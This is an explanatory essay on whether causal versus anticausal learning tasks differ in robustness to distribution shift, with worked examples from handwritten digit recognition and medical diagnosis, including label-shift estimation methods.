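# Does the causal direction of a learning task predict its robustness to distribution shift?

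## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning models predict one thing from another, and causation can run either way between the two. Predicting a fever from an infection goes from cause to effect, which computer scientists call *causal learning*. Inferring the infection from the fever goes from effect to cause, which they call *anticausal learning*. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that this direction helps determine how hard a task is. Other researchers have since concluded that a model that infers causes from effects should fail more easily when the data change.

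In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) held that most machine learning tasks predict a cause from its effect, because the label usually produces the observation. If they are right, and such tasks are also less robust to distribution shift, then much of machine learning is fragile, and an engineer should check the direction of a task before trusting a model in a new setting. Whether direction predicts robustness is a harder question to state precisely than it looks.

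### Causes, mechanisms and Bayes' rule

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. An *environment*, or *domain*, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, year or country. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) write Pᵉ(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y in environment e. A shift is then a move between environments with different joint distributions.

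*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines one variable as having a causal effect on another if an intervention that sets the first to different values changes the distribution of the second. By this definition, infection causes fever, because infecting people would give more of them fevers. Fever does not cause infection, because raising people's temperature in a sauna would not change how many of them were already infected.

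C is the cause and E is the effect. The *mechanism* is the process that produces E from C, represented by P(E | C). In the fever example, it covers how often and how strongly body temperature rises after an infection. Schölkopf and colleagues model it as a function φ(C, N), where the noise term N is everything else that affects the patient's temperature. P(C | E), the probability of infection given fever, can also be computed, but they do not call it a mechanism because no process in the body leads from the fever back to the infection.

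In *cause-to-effect learning* (causal learning), the input X is the cause and the target Y is the effect. In *effect-to-cause learning* (anticausal learning), Y is the cause and X is the effect. The model estimates P(Y | X) in both cases. When it predicts fever from infection, P(Y | X) describes the mechanism by which the cause produces the effect. When it infers infection from fever, that mechanism is described by P(X | Y), which has to be inverted with Bayes' rule to give P(Y | X).

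Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the joint distribution, and both always hold:

P(C, E) = P(C) P(E | C) = P(E) P(C | E)

They differ in what the pieces stand for. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should roughly carry over from one to the other. Split the same data the other way, into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), and neither piece carries over. Bayes' rule shows why:

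P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / P(E), where P(E) = Σ P(E | c) P(c), summed over the possible causes c

The backward conditional on the left depends on P(C). If infections become more common, a given fever is more likely to come from an infection, even though each infection is just as likely to cause a fever as before.

Guaranteeing that P(E | C) stays the same requires a further assumption, *independence of mechanisms*. Under this assumption, the distribution of a cause and the mechanism acting on it carry no information about each other and can change separately. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) splits the assumption into a part about influence and a part about information. For example, changing how common infections are does not change how bodies respond to them (influence), and knowing how common they are gives no information about how bodies respond (information).

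Schölkopf and colleagues present this as an assumption, which they find plausible for natural processes that work the same way whatever their input. Their example is splicing, a step in processing genetic transcripts, whose basic machinery may have stayed stable across species while the genomes diverged. They also cite cases from earlier work by Storkey in which P(C) and P(E | C) change together. Selection can cause this. A clinic that sees only people who felt ill enough to come in will record a higher rate of infection than the general population has, and more fevers per infection. A common cause can have the same effect. Age may affect both the chance of infection and the height of the fever, so a geriatric ward and a school would differ in both.

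Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few of its causal components. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, think that in medicine several parts of P(X, Y) change at once more often than not. These positions conflict less than they seem to. As Butler and colleagues point out, if an unrecorded variable affects both X and Y, a change in that variable will alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) together. A change to one component of the full causal system can therefore look like several changes to someone who has data only on X and Y.

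### What can change and what stays the same

Three kinds of shift come up repeatedly. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In *mechanism shift*, the process that produces the effect from the cause changes. How this affects P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) depends on which variable is the cause.

| Shift | What changes | Conditional left intact | Example |
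|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) | Predicting fever during an outbreak |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) | Inferring infection during an outbreak |
| Mechanism shift where X causes Y | P(Y ∣ X) | In general neither; P(X) stays | Predicting fever when a new strain causes it less often |
| Mechanism shift where Y causes X | P(X ∣ Y) | In general neither; P(Y) stays | Inferring infection when a new strain causes fever less often |

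The outbreak is a single event, but it appears twice in the table because it is a covariate shift for the person predicting fevers and a label shift for the person inferring infections. It changes P(Y | X) only for the person inferring infections. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes the same kind of shift in the opposite direction, in which prevention makes infections rarer while the clinical picture of infected people stays the same. The new strain also appears twice, and it changes P(Y | X) for both people.

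Predicting in the causal direction protects against changes in how common the cause is, but not against changes in the mechanism. Which task is more robust in practice therefore depends heavily on which kind of change is more frequent. Independence of mechanisms does not determine this, because the mechanism might change more often than the distribution of the cause even if the two change separately.

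Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that a trained model may need to change even if P(Y | X) stays the same. Training on limited data tends to produce a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were dense, but the new inputs may lie elsewhere. For example, a model that predicts fever, trained on patients with mild infections, may do badly on a ward full of severe ones even though human physiology hasn't changed.

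Terminology varies between authors. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as names for label shift. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) sorts shifts by the direction of the task, with "outcome shift" alongside covariate shift where X causes Y, and "presentation shift" alongside label shift where Y causes X. The word "mechanism" is the most likely to mislead, because it has a broad and a narrow sense. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) uses the broad sense, in which even a variable with no causes in the model has a mechanism, its own distribution, so an outbreak would count as a mechanism shift. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) calls that a change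 in a marginal mechanism and distinguishes it from a change in a causal mechanism. Only the narrow sense, a change in P(E | C), is useful for comparing the directions of tasks, because the broad sense includes both the shift that separates the two tasks and the shift that hurts both.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that anticausal prediction is fragile may mean that a certain kind of task, a certain kind of input, or a certain way of building the model is fragile. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

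The *task claim* is that whole tasks running from effect to cause are less robust than tasks running from cause to effect. As Schölkopf recalls the original position, one should expect robustness to covariate shift, and easier transfer, when predicting effect from cause. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) similarly says that methods for adapting a model to covariate shift should work in the causal direction and need not work in the other. Both statements are about covariate shift specifically. The much stronger claim that effect-to-cause models are fragile in general is not supported by the argument from independent mechanisms. The original argument for the task claim used handwritten digits, and medical diagnosis shows which shifts the claim covers. Text classification tasks can be sorted by direction to test it. The claim also matters for models of people, where copying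 someone's actions and inferring their goals run in different directions, and where a reward model (a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs) has to infer what people want from those judgements.

The *feature claim* is that, within a single task, a model will be more robust to distribution shift if it relies on causes of the target and ignores its effects. Suppose a model infers infection from recent contact with a sick relative and a raised temperature. Contact is a *causal feature* because it is a cause of infection, and temperature is an *anticausal feature* because it is an effect. If the feature claim is true, the model will be more robust if it relies on contact and ignores temperature.

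*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) states the theorem behind this claim before testing how far it applies. Suppose the inputs include every direct cause of Y, and the new environment differs from the old one only through interventions on the inputs, which can be arbitrarily large but don't change the mechanism that produces Y. The predictor that uses the causal mechanism then has the smallest possible worst-case error. Coloured digits, where the label determines a misleading colour, are an artificial illustration of the feature claim. Sixteen prediction tasks on tabular data test it under natural conditions.

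A *spurious feature* is an input whose association with the target holds in training but may not hold elsewhere. An anticausal feature, which is an effect of the target, need not be spurious. Fever, for example, is an effect of infection and good evidence for it in most hospitals and most years. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that non-causal features can be stable across domains and that several causal features are not. When every input is an effect of the target, the feature claim doesn't help, because applying it would leave the model with no inputs.

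The *model claim* is that, for the same effect-to-cause task, a generative classifier is more robust than a discriminative one. A *discriminative classifier* learns P(Y | X) directly, while a *generative classifier* learns P(X | Y) and then classifies by Bayes' rule. To diagnose infections from temperatures, for example, one can fit a curve giving the chance of infection at each temperature (discriminative), or describe the temperatures of infected and healthy people and see which description fits the patient better (generative). Schölkopf and colleagues recommended the generative approach for effect-to-cause tasks because P(X | Y) is then the mechanism and should survive a change in P(Y). Comparisons on image and text benchmarks test the model claim.

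If a generative and a discriminative classifier both fit the training distribution perfectly, Bayes' rule makes them the same function of X, so they will make the same errors. The generative classifier can be more robust only if someone replaces the old P(Y) with the new one, or if the two classifiers make different mistakes when they fit imperfectly. Replacing P(Y) requires some knowledge of the new environment. The difference in mistakes depends on training and architecture, and the causal argument alone does not determine which classifier will be more robust as a result.

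### Three measures of robustness

"More robust" has at least three meanings too. One can look at a predictor's accuracy in the new environment. One can look at the drop, the accuracy in the old environment minus the accuracy in the new one. Or one can look at the worst case over every environment the analyst allows, which Grunenwald and colleagues write as the problem of finding the predictor f that achieves

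min over f of max over e of Rᵉ(f)

where Rᵉ(f) is the expected error of f in environment e.

An experiment of theirs on film reviews shows how far these can disagree. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers replaced actors' names in some training reviews so that Morgan Freeman mostly went with praise and Adam Sandler with complaint. They then compared ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the pooled data, with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for patterns that hold equally well in every training environment. They tested both on reviews where the planted name agreed with the verdict, reviews with no planted name, and reviews where the name pointed the wrong way. Take the agreeing reviews as the old environment and the reviews with no planted name as the new one:

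| Measure | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new environment | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Drop from old to new | 11.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Worst case over all three kinds of review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Ordinary training does better than the other method on the first row and much worse on the other two, so which method is more robust depends on the shift. Ordinary training is the better choice for someone who expects the misleading names to disappear, but not for someone who fears they will reverse.

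The drop is the easiest of these to misread, because a small drop is useful only if accuracy is also decent. If two classes are equally common in every environment, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% in each and has no drop.

The worst case has a different weakness, because it depends entirely on which environments are listed. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) starts from the point that no predictor can be robust to every possible shift, so one has to specify which shifts are allowed. Guarding against enormous shifts can also increase error when the actual shift is small. Nastl and Hardt note that under mild interventions the best achievable error can be far below that of the causal predictor. In their simulations, causal features were the most accurate choice in the new environment only when the shift was strong. The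 theorem behind the feature claim concerns the worst case and doesn't guarantee higher accuracy in any particular new environment, such as another hospital.

The feature claim and the model claim are easy to test fairly, by building two predictors for the same task and testing both in the same new environment. The task claim is harder to test because it compares predictors for different tasks. Fevers may be easier to predict than infections in every hospital, in which case raw accuracies would not be evidence about the effect of direction. The drop in accuracy between the original and new environments is a better measure, but it needs careful interpretation because accuracy that starts low cannot fall far.

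## Handwritten digits: the original argument and two readings of a label

The argument grew out of a machine learning legend in which a neural network classifies tanks accurately but turns out to be relying on the weather or the time of day in the photographs. Schölkopf recalls hoping, around 2009 or 2010, that a classifier built on causal knowledge would avoid this mistake. He and his colleagues then noticed that many classifiers infer causes from effects. The tank story is about a misleading input, so it belongs with the feature claim, but the argument they developed is about whole tasks. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011) set it out in a working paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, and published a fuller version the next year.

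### The argument step by step

Schölkopf and colleagues apply independence of mechanisms to each direction in turn. If X causes Y, a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y | X), so they use the old P(Y | X) in the new environment.

If Y causes X, the assumption implies instead that P(X | Y) stays the same when P(Y) changes. P(Y | X) then changes with P(Y), as it did for the person inferring infections during an outbreak. Someone who knows the new P(Y) can use Bayes' rule to calculate the new P(Y | X).

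Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that Storkey had already described both cases in 2009. They added cases that need further assumptions, along with a prediction about when unlabelled data should help a model learn.

The 2011 and 2012 versions prove no theorems and consider only the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and no hidden common causes. Only the 2012 version warns that a model predicting an effect from its cause may still need adapting to new inputs.

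### A worked example with uniform noise

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model X = Y + N, where Y is the cause, X is the effect and N is independent noise. Let Y be uniform between 0 and 2, and N uniform between 0 and 1.

Predicting the effect X from its cause Y is easy. The noise averages 0.5, so E[X | Y], the average value of X for a given Y, is Y + 0.5.

Inferring the cause takes more work. Y can't be greater than X, because the noise is never negative, and it can't be less than X − 1, because the noise is never more than 1. It also has to lie between 0 and 2. All the values that meet these conditions are equally likely, so E[Y | X] is the midpoint of the interval they form:

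| Value of X | Possible values of Y | Best guess of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to X | X/2 |
| 1 to 2 | X − 1 to X | X − 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | X − 1 to 2 | (X + 1)/2 |

If Y now becomes uniform between 0 and 1, with the same noise as before, the rule for predicting the effect is still Y + 0.5, but the rule for inferring the cause changes. At X = 1.5, Y used to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the best guess was 1.0. Y can no longer exceed 1, so it must lie between 0.5 and 1, and the best guess falls to 0.75.

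How much this matters depends on the measure of robustness. After the shift, the old rule for inferring Y has a mean squared error of 1/16, while an updated rule would have an error of 1/24, so a third of the error is avoidable. But the old rule's error was also 1/16 before the shift, so an engineer who looked only at the drop in performance would see no problem. Predicting X from Y has a larger error, 1/12, in both environments, and no rule can reduce it. Other shifts would cause a drop in performance. For example, if Y collapsed to values very close to 0, the old rule's error would rise to about 1/12, while an updated rule would have almost no error.

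The same example shows what it means for one distribution to carry information about another. The density of X rises between 0 and 1, stays flat between 1 and 2, and falls between 2 and 3. Its slope changes at the same points as the slope of the rule for predicting Y, so someone who saw only values of X would learn something about that rule. The density of Y is flat, so it gives no information about the rule for predicting X, which is Y + 0.5.

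### Reading a digit

Schölkopf and colleagues apply the argument to handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement, and the movement produces an image. If the label Y stands for the intention, then Y causes the image X, and a program that reads digits infers a cause from its effect.

How common each digit is then matters whenever an image is ambiguous. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) shows a scrawl that could be a 5 or a 9. Suppose people are as likely to produce it when they mean to write a 5 as when they mean to write a 9. The chance that it is a 5 is one half if the two digits are equally common, but two thirds if 5s are twice as common as 9s, even though nobody's handwriting has changed. In practice, 9 is among the most common digits in the test set of MNIST, the best-known collection of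 handwritten digits, but it is especially rare in US ZIP codes, where 5 is among the most common.

Wagstaff assembled 10,000 ZIP codes from images of single digits, taking each code's digits from a single writer, and tested classifiers trained on MNIST. One, a support vector machine, misread 2.07% of single digits in the MNIST test set. If errors were independent and equally common for every digit, it would get about 9.9% of five-digit codes wrong, but it got 7.0% wrong. Wagstaff thinks the different mix of digits probably contributed, since some digits are easier to read than others. A change in P(Y) can therefore make a task easier while making the model's probabilities out of date.

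But other things also changed. High school students, whose digits are harder to read, wrote half of the MNIST test images but make up only about one in seven of the people who wrote the ZIP codes. Messy handwriting can also cause several digits in the same code to be misread, which counts as only one error.

A program in a sorting office has a further problem, because it receives new images without the intentions behind them. Suppose that every 5 or 9 comes out either 5-shaped or 9-shaped, and that writers produce the right shape nine times in ten. When the two digits are equally common, half of the images are 9-shaped. One day only 26% are. Here are two possible explanations:

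| | Fewer people write 9s | People write 9s differently |
|---|---|---|
| Share of digits meant as 9s | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that an intended 9 looks like a 9 | 90% | 42% |
| Share of images that are 9-shaped | 26% | 26% |
| Chance that a 5-shaped image is really a 9 | 3% | 39% |

Both columns contain the same mixture of shapes, but the images should be read very differently in each. Schölkopf and colleagues show how to recover the new P(Y) from unlabelled inputs if the mechanism is stable and different distributions of the cause always lead to different distributions of the effect. They offer only rough ideas for deciding whether the mechanism is stable, and these rely on extra assumptions, such as Gaussian noise. Someone predicting effects from causes doesn't face this problem when the inputs change, as long as independence of mechanisms holds, because under the argument they should keep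 the same P(Y | X).

### What the writer meant and what the annotator saw

Some researchers think image classification usually predicts an effect from its cause. People make most labels by looking at images, so the image causes the label, and a model trained on those labels imitates the annotators. If the image almost determines the label, and annotators follow the same practice in every environment, P(Y | X) should be stable. Ordinary training should then often succeed, although the model may still do poorly on images unlike those in the training data.

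This *annotation reading* and the *intention reading* of Schölkopf and colleagues agree that an intention produces an image, which leads an annotator to a label. They disagree about whether Y is the intention or the annotator's label. The choice depends on what the model is for. A post office wants to know where the sender meant a letter to go, so its target is the intention, even if it has to train its model on annotations.

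MNIST's labels partly fit both readings. Its images come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which asked Census Bureau staff and high school students to fill in forms with 130 digits, 13 of each kind. *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) describes the labels as relatively reliable because they come from these dedicated forms. The forms specified what people were supposed to write, so the label came before the image, as the intention reading requires. But NIST also says the classifications were checked by hand. If a checker changed a label because a digit looked like something else, that label is partly an effect of the image.

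In other datasets, a writer might choose a digit, draw it and then record what it was, so the writer's intention causes both the image and the label. Data on images and labels can't distinguish these arrangements, because each can produce the same joint distribution. Only an intervention reveals the difference. Changing the number on a form changes what the writer draws, but changing a label after it has been recorded doesn't affect the image.

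The two readings give the same answer when an image is unambiguous. If only someone intending a 7 could have produced an image x, then P(x | y) is zero for every other digit y. Bayes' rule then gives P(7 | x) = 1 no matter how rare 7s are, and an annotator will also call it a 7. Most MNIST images are unambiguous. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can recognize essentially all of its digits, and Wagstaff cites a classifier that reached 99.87% accuracy on the standard test set, which is 13 errors in 10,000. A moderate change in digit frequencies could therefore change the best answer for very few of these images, so label shift can do little harm in the best-known version of the task, even though handwritten digits are the standard illustration of the task claim. In USPS, an earlier and messier collection, people can't recognize a non-negligible fraction of the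 digits, so the digit the writer meant can differ from the one a reader sees.

For ambiguous images, the readings make different predictions:

| Change | If Y is the writer's intention | If Y is the annotator's label |
|---|---|---|
| Some digits become more common | P(Y ∣ X) changes | P(Y ∣ X) stays the same |
| New writers have a different style | P(Y ∣ X) can change | P(Y ∣ X) stays the same |
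| New annotators have different habits | P(Y ∣ X) stays the same | P(Y ∣ X) changes |

For example, many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American might take for a 7. If an American post office starts handling more European mail, an image like this becomes more likely to be a 1, but an American annotator may still label it a 7. A model that imitates the annotator would then score as well as before on annotated test images but send more letters to the wrong place.

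The annotation reading also requires annotators to judge each image without regard to how common the digits are. This is doubtful for unclear images, because the annotator is also inferring a cause from an effect. Someone who knows that 9s are rare in ZIP codes may choose 5 when a digit could be a 5 or a 9. If so, the annotator's P(Y | X) depends on digit frequencies.

In the original NIST data, Census staff wrote the training digits and students wrote the test digits. Wagstaff recounts that an evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organizations found the students' digits significantly more difficult. This looks like a failure under mechanism shift, but it could also be because NIST used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms. The students' writing may also be harder to read, even for a model that has trained on it. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the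 MNIST digits back to their writers and found evidence for this. MNIST mixes both groups in training and testing, yet the staff's half of the test set, which came from only 48 people, is so clean that it contributes little to the total error.

Even a cleaner experiment of this kind wouldn't settle which reading is right, because both are consistent with a fall in accuracy. New writers change the mechanism under the intention reading and only P(X) under the annotation reading, but even in the second case a model that wasn't trained on their style may do badly.

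Adversarial examples raise the same difficulty. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. An annotator would give the altered image the same label, so on the annotation reading P(Y | X) is unchanged, but the model still fails. Schölkopf has suggested that adversarial examples should be impossible, or at least harder to find, when a model predicts effects from causes. The well-known vulnerability of image classifiers counts against his suggestion on the annotation reading, but in its favour on the intention reading.

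### Inferring causes by search

Kilbertus and colleagues extended the argument to inputs outside the range of the training data. They call success on such inputs *strong generalization*, and success on new data from the training distribution *weak generalization*. Suppose a model is trained only on plain 7s and then tested on one with a dash through it. A person would give both the same label, but the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will.

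They expect strong generalization in the causal direction if nature's mechanisms are continuous and a model has learned the mechanism itself, not just an imitation that works on the training data. They describe the second condition as an intuitive belief. They are more pessimistic about the other direction, because a simple function can have a complicated inverse. For example, x + sin x is easy to compute from x, but no elementary formula recovers x. In some problems, a tiny measurement error in the effect leads to a huge error in the inferred cause.

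These examples show that inverting a mechanism can be hard, but not that it usually is. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that some inverses are as simple as the original functions. People also often need only coarse information about the cause. For example, the full cause of a handwritten 7 is a state of the writer's brain, but a digit reader only has to work out which of ten groups that state belongs to.

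For harder cases they propose search and validation. A program guesses a cause, uses a causal model to compute the effect that cause would have, compares this with the observed effect, and tries again if they don't match. An ordinary classifier can speed up the search by supplying the guesses. For instance, a program could identify a cat in a photograph by rendering objects from a large library at every angle until one rendering matched the photograph.

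Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a search can always find a cause that produces the observed effect, or establish that there isn't one, if it has access to the true causal model, the model is deterministic, and the number of possible causes is finite. The search can then try every cause. They conclude that this procedure can't be fooled, which is too strong when images are ambiguous. If a careless 5 and a careless 9 can produce the same image, the search will return whichever it reaches first. Choosing sensibly between them requires knowing how common each digit is, which brings back the dependence on P(Y). The causal model also has to remain correct, and a new group of writers could make it wrong, so search is most useful when unfamiliar causes act through a known mechanism.

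Kilbertus and colleagues report no new experiments, but they cite successful uses of the idea. Physicists estimated the masses and spins of two merging black holes from gravitational waves by simulating the signals for hundreds of thousands of possible settings and matching them against the recording. They could do this because they already had a good model of the physics. Handwriting is a harder test because the program has to learn how people write. Kilbertus and colleagues also cite Lake and others, whose program learned to compose characters from pen strokes and generalized better than earlier methods.

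### When causes and mechanisms change together

The 2012 argument depends on independence of mechanisms, and the digits show several ways this independence can fail. The NIST forms protected it by requiring everyone to write the same number of each digit, so a change of writers could alter the handwriting without altering the digit frequencies. Ordinary mail has no such protection, because a writer's country affects both which postal codes they write and whether they put a dash through their 7s. Moving a digit reader from American to French mail would change P(Y) and P(X | Y) together, and correcting for the new digit frequencies would fix only part of the problem.

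Selection can have the same effect. The full NIST collection contains an average of 113 digits per writer instead of 130, and Wagstaff suggests incomplete forms or illegible entries as possible reasons. Suppose that the compilers threw out illegible digits, and that hurried 5s are illegible more often than hurried 1s. The remaining data would contain fewer 5s, and those 5s would be neater than the ones people write. P(Y) and P(X | Y) would both differ from their values in the original forms, even though no writer had changed anything.

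A mechanism may also adapt to its inputs. A clerk who writes many 1s and 7s might start crossing the 7s to distinguish them from the 1s, so the frequency of the digits would affect how the clerk writes them. Schölkopf gives a virtual reality headset as an extreme case. Normally, moving your head changes your view of a scene but not the scene itself. The headset tracks your head and adjusts the display to match, which breaks the independence between scene and viewpoint and makes you see objects that aren't there.

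When causes and mechanisms change together, the argument for the robustness of predicting in the causal direction no longer applies, and a change in P(X) is a reason to suspect that P(Y | X) has changed too. This can happen because people respond to the model. Schölkopf discusses a system that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan from their current debts and their addresses. Applicants could improve their scores by paying off debts, which probably does make repayment more likely, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. If many of them moved just to get a better score, the distribution of addresses would change, and an expensive address would become weaker evidence that someone will repay.

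## Medical diagnosis: when the disease rate or the symptoms change

A disease produces symptoms and test results, so a doctor who reasons from a test result to a disease is inferring a cause from its effect. This direction is clearer than for digits, as long as the target is the disease itself and not another doctor's reading of the same scan. Medicine also has both kinds of change that matter to the task claim, because diseases become more or less common and hospitals replace the equipment that detects them.

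Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A laboratory manager uses these figures to predict test results from illness, which goes from cause to effect. A doctor infers illness from the results. At first half the patients are ill, and then the clinic goes through one of three changes:

| | At first | Fewer people ill | Weaker test | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
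| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Ill patients who test positive | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All patients who test positive | 50% | 18% | 35% | 15% |
| Chance of illness after a positive result | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Chance of illness after a negative result | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

### A rarer disease

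When the share of ill patients falls to 10%, 100 out of every 1,000 patients are ill. Of these, 90 test positive, as do 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The chance that a patient who tests positive is ill therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.50. The manager's figures are still right because the test works as it did before.

A doctor who calls every positive patient ill and every negative patient healthy is right 90% of the time both before and after the change, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. The doctor's probabilities are wrong after the change, which matters if the doctor is using them to decide whether to operate. If the disease rate fell further, to 5%, the old rule would still be right 90% of the time, but calling everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time.

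Disease rates change often. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and evolving clinical practice among the reasons. The usual methods for developing medical models still don't handle these changes well enough, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026).

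### Estimating the new disease rate

The doctor can correct the probabilities without finding out who is ill. Call the new disease rate π. If the test works as before, the share of positive results must satisfy

0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.18

so π = 0.10. Bayes' rule then gives the right answers, 0.50 after a positive result and 0.01 after a negative one.

Epidemiologists had published an estimator of this kind by 1966. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the idea to any number of labels and almost any trained classifier. They imagine a model that learned to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January the same model flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know how common pneumonia has really become. Their method solves the equation

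μ = Cw

Here μ lists how often the model predicts each label in the new environment. C is the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of the original patients for whom the model predicts i and the truth is j. The unknown w lists, for each label, its new frequency divided by its old one. In the example this gives two equations:

0.18 = 0.45w₁ + 0.05w₂

0.82 = 0.05w₁ + 0.45w₂

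The solution is w₁ = 0.2 for illness and w₂ = 1.8 for health. Multiplying each weight by the old frequency of 50% gives 10% ill and 90% healthy. An engineer can then use Bayes' rule to adjust the model's predictions, or retrain the model with the old patients weighted by w.

The method works because the model's prediction depends on the disease only through X. If P(X | Y) stays the same, the model makes each kind of mistake as often as before among patients with the same disease. The method therefore works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as someone has measured its mistakes.

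Solving for w requires inverting C, which is impossible if the model's predictions don't distinguish between two labels. A test that is positive for half of ill patients and half of healthy ones will be positive for half of all patients, whatever the disease rate. If a test is only slightly better, C has an inverse, but a very unstable one. With 1,000 new patients, 10% of them ill, the original test estimates the disease rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the test were positive for 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the standard error would be about 16 points.

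The training data must also include every label that occurs in the new environment. Medical data sometimes don't meet this condition. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a related failure, in which one group of patients was labelled under a standard that omitted one of the tumour types. The estimation methods tested in that paper didn't detect the omission from the data, so the correction had to come from the documentation.

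A method that predates the work of Lipton and colleagues makes better use of the same data. It starts from the old disease rate, calculates each new patient's chance of illness, takes the average as the new disease rate, and repeats. In the example, the estimates go from 0.50 to 0.24, 0.16 and 0.13, and settle at 0.10. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that this method can reduce the mean squared error of the estimates by a factor of 2 to 10 compared with the confusion matrix. They explain that the usual confusion matrix loses information because it counts a patient who scores 0.51 the same as one who scores 0.99. But the older method needs well-calibrated scores, which means that about 70% of the patients who score 0.7 should be ill. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report a newer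 method that does even better on handwritten digits and small photographs.

These results are weaker evidence about hospitals than about algorithms. Lipton and colleagues, for example, created their shifts by resampling images, so P(X | Y) stayed the same by design. Their experiments show that the correction works when its main assumption holds, but not how often that assumption holds in a clinic.

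A clinic can also estimate the new disease rate directly by following up a small group of patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses such a group to choose a single constant and adds it to the log-odds of every prediction. Bayes' rule gives the same form of correction for a change in the disease rate. In the example, the constant is log(1/9), or about −2.2. Follow-up can take years for some outcomes, such as whether a patient suffers an event within two years.

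### A weaker test

Suppose the share of patients who are ill returns to half, but a new batch of tests detects only 60% of ill patients. Predicting from cause to effect doesn't protect the manager from this shift, who still expects 90% of ill patients to test positive, which is 30 percentage points too high. For the doctor, the chance of illness falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 after a positive result, but rises from 0.10 to 0.31 after a negative one.

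It's hard to say whether the manager or the doctor does worse. Their probabilities are both wrong by an average of 15 percentage points across all patients, although this tie is a coincidence of the numbers. The manager's mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is higher (0.045 against 0.029). Their accuracy falls equally, from 90% to 75%, because both are right about a patient exactly when the illness and the test result agree.

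Label-shift correction would make the doctor's estimates worse. The share of positive results has fallen to 35%, so the correction would put the disease rate at 31%, although it is still 50%. The doctor would then estimate the chance of illness at 0.80 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one. Both are further from the true values than the old estimates of 0.90 and 0.10.

If only 5% of patients tested positive, the estimated disease rate would be below zero, because even a completely healthy population should produce 10% positives. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, which is sensible when a disease is rare and the estimate is noisy. But a clearly negative estimate in a large sample is a good reason to suspect that the test has changed. When the inputs contain more than a yes or no, Lipton and colleagues also suggest reweighting the old patients by w and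 comparing their inputs with those of the new patients. If only the disease rate has changed, the two should match.

The disease rate and the mechanism may well change together. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model moved from a hospital to primary care, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. There may be fewer ill patients, and the disease may be harder to detect in those who have it. In the last column of the table, 10% of patients are ill and the test detects 60% of them. Label-shift correction would estimate the disease rate at about 6%. After a positive result, it would put the chance of illness at 38%, close to the true 40% and far better than the original 90%, which would help a doctor decide whom to treat. After a negative result, it would put the chance at 0.7% when it is really 4.7%, which would mislead a doctor deciding whom to send home.

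### Learning from patients without diagnoses

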